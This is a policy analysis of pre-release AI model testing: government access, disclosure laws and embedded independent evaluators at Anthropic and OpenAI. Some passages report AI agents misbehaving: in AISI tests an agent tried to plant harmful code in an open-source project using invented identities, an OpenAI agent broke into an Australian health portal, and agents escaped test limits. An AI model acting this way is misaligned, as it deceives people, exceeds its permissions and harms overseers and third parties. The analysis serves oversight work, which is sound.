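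A formal licence would at least come with published criteria and, usually, a right of appeal. An informal request has neither, and it leaves the public unsure whether officials or the company decided to hold a model back. A developer that sells to federal agencies will probably find it harder to refuse such a request than one with no government business.

### What to agree in writing

A developer can't change the order, but it can negotiate terms before it hands over a model. The requests in the last column are suggestions.

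| Matter | What the order provides | What the developer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | The NSA director decides, using classified tests | A decision by a fixed date, with reasons that an employee with a security clearance can read |
| Length of access | Up to 30 days | Fixed start and end dates, with no extension if the agencies start late |
| Findings | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | Serious flaws within a day, and everything else by day 20 |
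| Use of the model | "Appropriate" requirements | Testing only, unless the developer agrees to another use |
| Trusted partners | Joint selection | A date after which the developer can choose alone |
| Requests to delay | Nothing | A written request that names the law behind it or confirms that it is only advice |

Getting the findings by day 20 would leave ten days to repair a filter or remove a risky tool before the partners get the model. That wouldn't be enough time to retrain the model, so the developer should also have a fallback version ready for the partners.

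The agencies may refuse some of these terms, especially if the developer is small and needs their goodwill. The term most worth insisting on is that officials put any request for delay in writing. If an official won't, the developer should keep its own dated note of who asked, what they wanted and what they said would happen if the developer refused. Without one, its board may be unable to tell later whether the company took advice or obeyed an order.

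## Notifying other governments

A developer's home state can order it to hold back a model, but a host state usually has to ask for access, which either the developer or the home state can refuse. Britain has had more early access than most host states, but it learned in September 2026 that it could easily lose that access.

### Testing by agreement

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It says it also helps companies make their models safer and informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating powerful models, so a developer that shares a model with it can expect serious testing.

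In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers tried to get round early safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to change its defences (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Testers who get access only after launch may find the same weaknesses, but the public will already be using the model.

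In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations given access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Four days earlier, the US government had made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access. A peer complained in the same debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the company had been given less than 90 minutes to comply. AISI's early access had helped Britain identify risks, but it gave Britain no say over whether its citizens could use the models.

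Outsiders often can't tell which models AISI has seen. In January 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The government replied that it gives no "running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government became more willing to name models in September, when critics were asking whether AISI had lost its access.

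### Mythos 5.1 and the request to let US agencies test first

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before the launch. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

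OpenAI did share its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, that month. AISI tested it before the public release, and British officials cited this whenever journalists asked about Mythos.

Anthropic said publicly that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. The statement gave no reason for the restriction. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for it, but they had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language report.

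They had some reason for suspicion. Ticong points out that AISI had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, even though it too had gone only to selected US organisations after a US government review.

AISI's exclusion may also be linked to its work on Mythos 5. Weeks before the new launch, the institute reported 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the provider's cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. That pause could have contributed to AISI's exclusion, but Anthropic did not give it as the reason, and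 it doesn't explain why the restriction applied only outside the US.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Neither company confirmed to Kelly that it had withheld the models launched that week.

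A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos, Fable and Astra, unless US agencies finished testing each model early enough for AISI to then test it before launch.

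The British government answered that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it was still working closely with the US government and both companies. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", such as GPT-6 Astra. The letter came before Politico's report, so it doesn't show that AISI's access to later models was assured.

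The companies had to either turn away a skilled tester or annoy the White House. Annoying the White House was probably the greater risk for Anthropic, which had lost two models to a government order in June.

### The October reversal

On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles had brought ministers and technology executives together.

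Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not list all the models or say that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The reported US request had named OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model doesn't show that the hold on those two companies had ended.

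Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. He also said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The developers can still refuse, and the US government could repeat its request. A developer planning to share its next model with AISI should therefore ask its home government about that model specifically and get the answer in writing.

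### Bearing the risk but looking second

The US government's reason for seeing a model first applies just as well to Britain. Officials who know what a model can attack can repair their own systems before criminals get access to it, and the later they see the model, the less time they have. Narayan announced a task force for these repairs and said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

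Suppose a new model can break into a program that American and British hospitals use, and the hospitals need 40 days to install a fix. US agencies get the model 44 days before general release, find the flaw on the first day and warn American hospitals, which finish installing the fix 3 or 4 days before release. If British officials first see the model on release day, British hospitals are exposed for at least 40 days. If the officials get it 14 days before release, the exposure falls to about 26 days.

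Britain could avoid this harm without the model. If US officials or the developer told Britain about the flaw when they found it, British hospitals could install the fix just as early. A fix from the program's maker would help both countries at once. But American testers have little reason to examine software that only British hospitals use, or to check whether the model's safeguards work in Welsh. A host state needs its own testers, or at least someone willing to run its tests, to find such problems.

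Host governments also need prompt notice of incidents that affect them, because a model can cause harm in a country before anyone plans to launch it there. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal and gained access to files. Australian officials disclosed the breach in September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The breach reportedly happened during testing, so notice of the model's release date would have come too late.

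Good arguments support a short period in which only the home state tests the model. A powerful model could leak from any additional organisation that holds it, and a foreign intelligence service might want to use it for attacks. The home state is also better placed to make the developer fix the problems it finds. AISI's test of Mythos 5, which reached a real software project, shows that giving a capable agent to another tester can create a new risk.

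How much time this order of testing adds depends mainly on how long the foreign testers wait. CAISI has about an eighth of AISI's budget, so asking AISI to wait leaves the better-funded tester idle. The NSA and other US agencies can add resources, but they can't make up for the time AISI loses. In the earlier timetable, the government and independent evaluators tested a snapshot at the same time, and it had to be ready 61 days before launch. If AISI had to wait for a full 30-day US review and then needed 20 business days, the snapshot would have to be ready 89 days before launch. If AISI could start after the first 10 days of the US review, 69 days would be enough.

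A developer under pressure might instead give AISI access only in the last two weeks before release, when trusted partners have the model. That would keep a promise of access "before release", but AISI would have only 10 business days to test the model, and the developer would have almost no time to fix what AISI found.

Foreign companies can also get access to a model later than American ones. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the US government let some US companies have Mythos again two weeks after the June cut-off. The European Commission had warned that security was a shared concern and that restrictions should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika. According to the same report, Britain's Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.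 A host state that uses a model in its hospitals has to plan for the model's sudden withdrawal as well as its misuse.

### What to offer when the model can't be shared

A developer that can't share its model with a foreign tester can still give useful notice. It can say when it plans to launch, which kinds of system the model is good at attacking, and when it expects to be able to share it. It can also report a flaw in a host state's software to the software's maintainers. The home government may object to some of this too, particularly if it hasn't finished repairing its own systems, so the developer should settle what it may say before testing starts.

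The developer could also offer early access to the version with full safeguards. Testers could then check whether the safeguards hold, although they would learn less about what the underlying model can do. Checking the safeguards matters a great deal for a pair like Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share an underlying model. A successful attack on the public version's safeguards could give an ordinary user abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted users.

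Any promise to a host state should allow for the home state's power to intervene. The developer could say, "We will give you this snapshot by 1 May unless our government objects, and we will tell you within a day if it does." The developer may not be free to explain the objection, but the host state would at least know that it had not received the model and could make other plans. Without such a clause, officials may spend weeks wondering whether the company or its government has denied them access, as British officials did in September.

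A developer could sensibly send basic notice to many governments but give access to the model only to those with secure facilities and competent testers. Sending the model to every government whose citizens might use it would be reckless. Most governments would still depend on tests run by others, which is a good reason for the developer to let the testing governments share their findings.

### Notices that the law requires

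Legislators in the European Union and several US states have given themselves a firmer right to information than Britain has. Their laws require developers to file notices and reports, but the filings described here are not requests for approval. Once a developer has filed, it doesn't have to wait for an answer before launching. (The EU can restrict a model under separate powers.)

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets the test once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The notice is due within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of the developer learning that it will, and must include the information showing that the model meets the test. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but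 the Commission can reject the argument.

This deadline can come long before release. Suppose a training run will use 5 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady rate over 100 days. It passes the threshold on the second day, and the developer knows this before the run starts. If the run starts on 1 November 2026, the developer should notify the Commission by 15 November at the latest, 198 days before a launch on 1 June 2027. Nobody can yet say how dangerous the finished model will be, so the notice gives early warning but very little evidence about risk.

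Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice send the evidence to the AI Office much later, in a Model Report. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. Signatories must also justify their decision to go ahead and state whether outside input informed it. The report is therefore one of the few official documents in which a regulator can see whether a consultation had any influence.

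Signatories to the Code must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the EU market. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code doesn't forbid sending a draft earlier, and a developer that wants the AI Office's advice should send one well before launch.

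California's SB 53 relies mostly on publication. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. Officials could learn about a model from those summaries before its release, depending on when the summaries are due.

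New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much of California's approach, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The table lists the main filings, counting general release as day 0.

| Law or code | What the developer provides | Who receives it | When | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of a model with systemic risk | European Commission | Within 14 days of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will | Usually, often by months |
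| EU Code of Practice | Model Report | AI Office | By day 0, or about day 21 if an interim report comes first | By release at the latest, unless delayed |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report | The public | By day 0, or earlier if partners get the model first | By release at the latest |
| California SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another schedule given to the office in writing | Possibly |
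| California SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | If the incident happens then |
| New York RAISE Act | Transparency report | The public | By day 0, from 2027 | By release at the latest |
| New York RAISE Act | Report of a safety incident | The state | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | If the incident happens then |

Ziosi reports that California's law has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, SB 315. A developer shouldn't assume that SB 315's deadlines match California's, since New York borrowed heavily from California's law but chose a different deadline for reporting incidents.

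A trusted-partner stage can make some legal filings due before day 0. Under SB 53, "deploying" a model includes making it available to another organisation to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving AISI a snapshot for testing should therefore not trigger the transparency report, but giving it to a bank that will scan its own software probably does. In the earlier timetable, partners get the model two weeks before the public, so the Californian report could be due on day −14. If a partner is in the EU, giving it early access may also count as placing the model on the market there.

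The September launch combined public reporting with restricted access. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on launch day, covering tests under its Frontier Compliance Framework and METR's external testing. Anyone in Britain, including AISI, could read that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released, but AISI couldn't check the claim on the unreleased model.

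Britain's AISI can learn a great deal from a model before launch, but only if the developer agrees and the US government doesn't object. The European Commission has a legal right to hear about a model months before launch, but may not receive the most useful document until launch day. A host state that wanted to influence releases would need both early access and a legal right to it. Some British politicians have begun to doubt the voluntary approach. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons science committee asked Narayan for an update on AI safety after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July.

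The case for filing at launch is that governments need evidence before they write stricter rules. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which acting too early could lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence about risks. Reports filed on launch day can serve this purpose well, because officials can compare them across models and use them to write the next law, but they do much less to protect people who might be harmed by the model launched that day.

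Incident reports may be more useful to a host state than launch reports, because they describe something that has gone wrong. But Californian law requires developers to send them to Californian authorities. If a model being tested in San Francisco breaks into a computer in Canberra, the developer should tell the Australian government directly and not assume that American officials will pass this on.

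### When India asked developers to seek permission

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued a non-binding advisory asking technology companies to get government permission, rather than just give notice, before releasing AI models that they considered unreliable or were still testing. It also asked them to report back within 15 days, according to DeepLearning.AI's *India Warns Devs*.

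Officials then had to explain which companies the advisory covered. One minister said it applied to large, "significant" platforms and not to startups, but did not define "significant". Another said it was aimed at AI for social media, not for farming or healthcare. Companies still had no clear test for reliability or clear idea of what would happen if they ignored the advisory. The first minister wrote that companies that complied would avoid lawsuits from consumers, so following the voluntary request seemed to offer legal protection.

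The ministry had a real problem, because India was approaching an election and campaigns were increasingly using AI-generated advertisements. A host state might also reasonably want advance notice of a release like Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 on Indian users in 2022. But the advisory followed a dispute over an answer from Google's Gemini about whether an Indian leader was a fascist. Officials condemned the model as unreliable and potentially illegal, and Google changed it. A government that can withhold permission from an "unreliable" model may apply that label to one that embarrasses its leaders, so a developer needs to know what test officials will use.

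On 15 March 2024, two weeks after the original advisory, the ministry replaced it with one that dropped the request for permission. The new version still asked companies to label unreliable models and warn users about their possible errors. India had tried to get a say over releases without a binding law, published criteria or an established body to test the models.

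## Giving independent evaluators access and the right to publish

Small nonprofits have much of the testing skill that India's ministry lacked. Their influence on a release depends on how much the developer lets them see and publish. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic described a scheme with three tiers of access, in which evaluators who see more also have more freedom to publish.

### Anthropic's three tiers

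Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate one narrow question and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report, according to Reuters. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

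In the middle tier, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but evaluators can challenge them publicly.

The top tier adds access close to an employee's, and so far only METR's team of six has it. They have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture.

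According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers and it fears a leak. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after an internal check, when a question really depends on them. METR has signed binding agreements in return, and it keeps the team's work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

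None of the tiers lets an evaluator delay a launch. Anthropic has said it will keep training and releasing models while it works with evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

The approval rule in the lowest tier is the hardest to justify. A review of biological weapons may contain details that would help an attacker, but Anthropic could remove those details without also having the right to block the conclusions. Anthropic says it requires approval of new evaluators' reports because they are still learning how its models work and the two sides are still building a relationship. A new evaluator may well misread a test, but a right to comment on the draft would let Anthropic point out the mistake and leave the evaluator to decide whether to correct it.

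A developer that insists on approving what evaluators publish could at least agree to respond within, say, ten business days and let the evaluator disclose a refusal. Otherwise, when an evaluator publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether it found nothing or the developer blocked an embarrassing finding.

### What the developer can black out

In September 2026, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed people quoted by Reuters in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that the description of strict control did not fit all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't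 seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, which is a real problem for the companies. Suppose an evaluator learns that a developer tripled the computing power it uses for one kind of training, and that the model's hacking ability then rose sharply. A competitor would like to know that figure, but a reader also needs it to judge how dangerous the next model will be.

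If Anthropic redacted such a figure, METR could still publish its conclusion, say that some evidence is missing and say whether it thought the redaction was justified. Readers would have to trust METR about the missing evidence, but they would know that the two sides disagreed. Under a general confidentiality clause, they might not learn about the disagreement at all. A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and a developer could call almost anything confidential.

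In March 2026, before it joined the top tier, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public. It also tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence that readers couldn't see.

Agreeing on redaction categories in advance helps because neither side yet knows which of them the categories will favour. The developer and evaluator could test the categories on an old report before work begins. If they would have removed half of that report's evidence, they are too broad.

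The agreement should also cover when evaluators can publish. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. Customers could read it before they signed up, but outsiders had no time to press for a delay.

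### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that describe access more precisely than phrases like "deep access". They are based on what an evaluator can do with the model and what it knows about it:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word.
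- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine all the internal workings and train the model further.

The difference can decide whether a test finds anything. Suppose a model asked to name a particular dangerous ingredient gets it right only once in 1,000 answers. An AL1 tester who asks 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing the right answer at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). An AL2 tester can calculate how likely that answer is from the log-probabilities, without waiting for the model to give it. This works well for short answers but much less well for tasks that take the model hundreds of steps. An AL3 tester could also train the model briefly on similar questions, to check for knowledge that its answers don't normally show.

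Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for even larger jumps or when the decision to deploy depends on the results. A developer that asks an evaluator whether a much stronger model is safe to release should therefore offer AL3, or explain why it can't. Charnock and colleagues also match the levels, by their own reading, to three phrases in the EU Code of Practice, which says that "appropriate" access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes".

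Giving evaluators deeper access takes staff time and exposes some of the developer's confidential information. An outsider who can see a model's log-probabilities can work out some details of its size and design. So a developer that withholds its model's architecture, as Anthropic does with METR, could still reveal some of it through the tests it allows.

Anthropic's tiers correspond only roughly to these levels.

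| Anthropic's tier | Closest level | How they differ | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow review | AL1 | SecureBio is reviewing a written chapter, which may involve more documents and less contact with the model | Anthropic |
| Wider access | AL2 | Anthropic promises more information, but not necessarily a view of the model's internal workings | The evaluator, after redactions |
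| Employee-like access | AL3 | METR does not get the architecture, and what it can do with a model depends on what Anthropic's risk teams can do | The evaluator, after redactions |

The levels don't cover publication at all, so the developer and evaluator should settle that separately from access, even if Anthropic's scheme combines them.

### Testing whether an evaluator is independent

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions are that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what it finds.

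These are good conditions, but an evaluator could meet all of them and still have a reason to soften its findings. Suppose a firm earns $40 million a year from evaluating one developer, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 70%. The report would cost the firm an expected $8 million in the next year alone (0.2 × $40 million), even though nothing in the contract ties its fee to its findings. Anyone judging an evaluator should therefore also ask who chose it and who can end its access.

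METR does well on financial independence. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But in an older statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it computing credits and some non-public access. Critics such as David Sacks also question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

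The arrangement's weaker point is that Anthropic chose the evaluator and can presumably end its access, since Anthropic set up the arrangement voluntarily. A fixed two-year term would help, with early termination only for a serious breach of security or confidentiality, and a right for the evaluator to say publicly that its access had ended.

METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its statements about funding. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator. One case can't prove that evaluators can safely publish harsh reviews, but METR plainly did not have to flatter Anthropic to be invited back.

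SecureBio has a different conflict. It helped develop several of the biology tests that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card. One tested whether a model could design pieces of DNA that assemble into a dangerous virus without alerting the companies that make DNA to order. If the August risk report relies on the same tests, SecureBio is partly reviewing its own work. It will understand the tests better than almost anyone, but it may be slow to notice a flaw in their design. Anthropic could ask another biologist to review that part of the report.

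### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Accenture has far more business with Anthropic than METR or SecureBio do. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use its Claude models. The two companies would sell a joint product and invest in a centre for developing new services. Tens of thousands of Accenture's programmers would also use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Nine months later, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

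Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. If they spend it evenly over that period, they will together spend at least $400 million a year, or 40 times CAISSI's budget. The expected spending is for evaluation capacity in general, so it isn't a fee for testing Claude and could include work for other developers.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that Accenture has learned how customers use AI in practice by working for businesses and governments in many industries. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluation work, which includes attacking models to expose their flaws and testing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

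Anthropic agrees that an evaluator's funding should not come from its client. It says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund, but that the work is too urgent to wait for that. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic made this argument while announcing that it had agreed to pay Accenture directly.

Accenture gains a new line of business. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers too, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, had described the 2025 deal as a way to help clients move from experimenting with AI to using it throughout their businesses. Those clients will want someone to vouch for the model, and Accenture can now help provide that assurance as well as sell them the installation.

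| Question | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR, under the plan discussed in September | Anthropic |
| Who chose it? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who can end the access? | Probably Anthropic | Probably Anthropic |
| Does it have other business with Anthropic? | It says it takes no money from AI companies | Yes, a large amount |

Accenture therefore fails the researchers' condition about other business. It also seems to fall short of Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators, published a month after the Accenture deal, which include financial and operational independence from the company being evaluated.

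Accenture's work still has some value despite the conflict. An Accenture evaluator who finds that Claude Code exposes customers' data would upset colleagues who sell it, but those colleagues would also be blamed if a bank lost its records, so Accenture has good reason to find faults its clients would notice. Like other deployment partners, it has less reason to look for rare catastrophes, so Anthropic should rely on others for those.

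Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This doesn't solve the problem, because although Accenture has less reason to favour one developer over the other, it has more reason to want businesses to keep buying AI from both.

Accounting had a similar problem. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. An equally strict rule for AI would exclude Accenture, and perhaps most large consultancies, from a field that is already short of people. A weaker rule could require that evaluators' pay and promotion not depend on sales of the developer's products, and that every report list the firm's other contracts with the developer.

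With a pooled fund, developers would no longer directly pay the evaluators who assess their models. Suppose five developers each paid $20 million a year into a fund, and a separate body chose the evaluators and paid them. A developer that disliked a report could neither cut the evaluator's fee nor choose a more lenient one next time. The developer could still make access difficult, so the fund would also need the power to report uncooperative developers. The fund might also be slow to hire evaluators for a model that launches in six weeks.

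### Six evaluators and the bank examiners

Anthropic admits that its comparison with resident bank examiners isn't perfect, and Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks it weakens the company's case. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of earlier examinations. Six people with employee-level access get as many documents as an employee does, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up.

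A rough calculation supports him. Suppose Anthropic has 1,000 internal incident records and a team of six has time to read 60. If 10 of the records show the same serious fault, a random sample of 60 has about a 46% chance of including at least one. If only one record shows the fault, the chance is 6%. A team of 30 that read 300 records would raise these chances to about 97% and 30%. Six people can probably detect a common problem, but if they don't find a rare one, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

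Small teams can still find a great deal when their task is narrow and has a clear target. In 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. One METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in the spring. A general audit of a developer is broader and lacks such a clear target.

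Bank examiners also work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only write about what Anthropic does. Even a much larger team would lack that authority, so Krell's proposal that Anthropic add evaluators as its models become more capable would address only half the problem. The proposal is still sensible, and until Anthropic adopts it, METR could list in each report what its team did not have time to examine.

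Embedded evaluators can do better than reviewing a random sample of records if employees tell them which ones matter. Anthropic's employees can speak to METR fairly freely. At OpenAI, such conversations have become the main point of dispute.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo is studying whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, and it will publish two reports. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. METR sets its own priorities within the limits of that run.

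Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator has reason to please a client that might buy it, so Goodfire's refusal is somewhat reassuring.

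Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough. It also plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for the public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). The 2027 study deals more directly with release decisions than the other tasks OpenAI has announced, and OpenAI should bring it forward if it wants advice on models due before then.

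Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions that it and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It can also ask Apollo to redact material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

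Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Sydney Von Arx, who criticised the programme when it began, said employees "help you find your blind spots". An approved list is poorly suited to this, because OpenAI compiles it before anyone knows which employees have noticed a problem.

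Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company's monitors were off for a weekend. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. This protects OpenAI from having rumors published, and readers who see several refusals on one subject will draw conclusions. But the rule helps only if the engineer tells Apollo about the problem.

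In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling staff in writing which subjects they can discuss with evaluators without permission.

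Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees with Von Arx that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. On paper, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is clearly stronger because it covers the company's risks in general and lets staff talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also welcomed embedded evaluators, but he warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. That could easily happen, because there are few qualified evaluators and developers are free to choose among them.

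### The White House accord and California's registry

The White House accord encourages the companies that signed it to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", so a company could follow this advice by working only with an auditor. An auditor typically checks whether a company follows its own procedures, while an evaluator tests what the model does. An accounting firm could confirm that a developer's safety committee met before every launch even if no one outside the company had tested a model.

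According to CNBC, it is still unclear who will fund these outsiders, what access they will get and how they will report. According to IT Pro, OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, and describes those commitments as "independent assessments of our safety controls". Under that description, a company could meet its commitment by having outsiders review its filters and monitoring, even if they never consider whether it should release the model.

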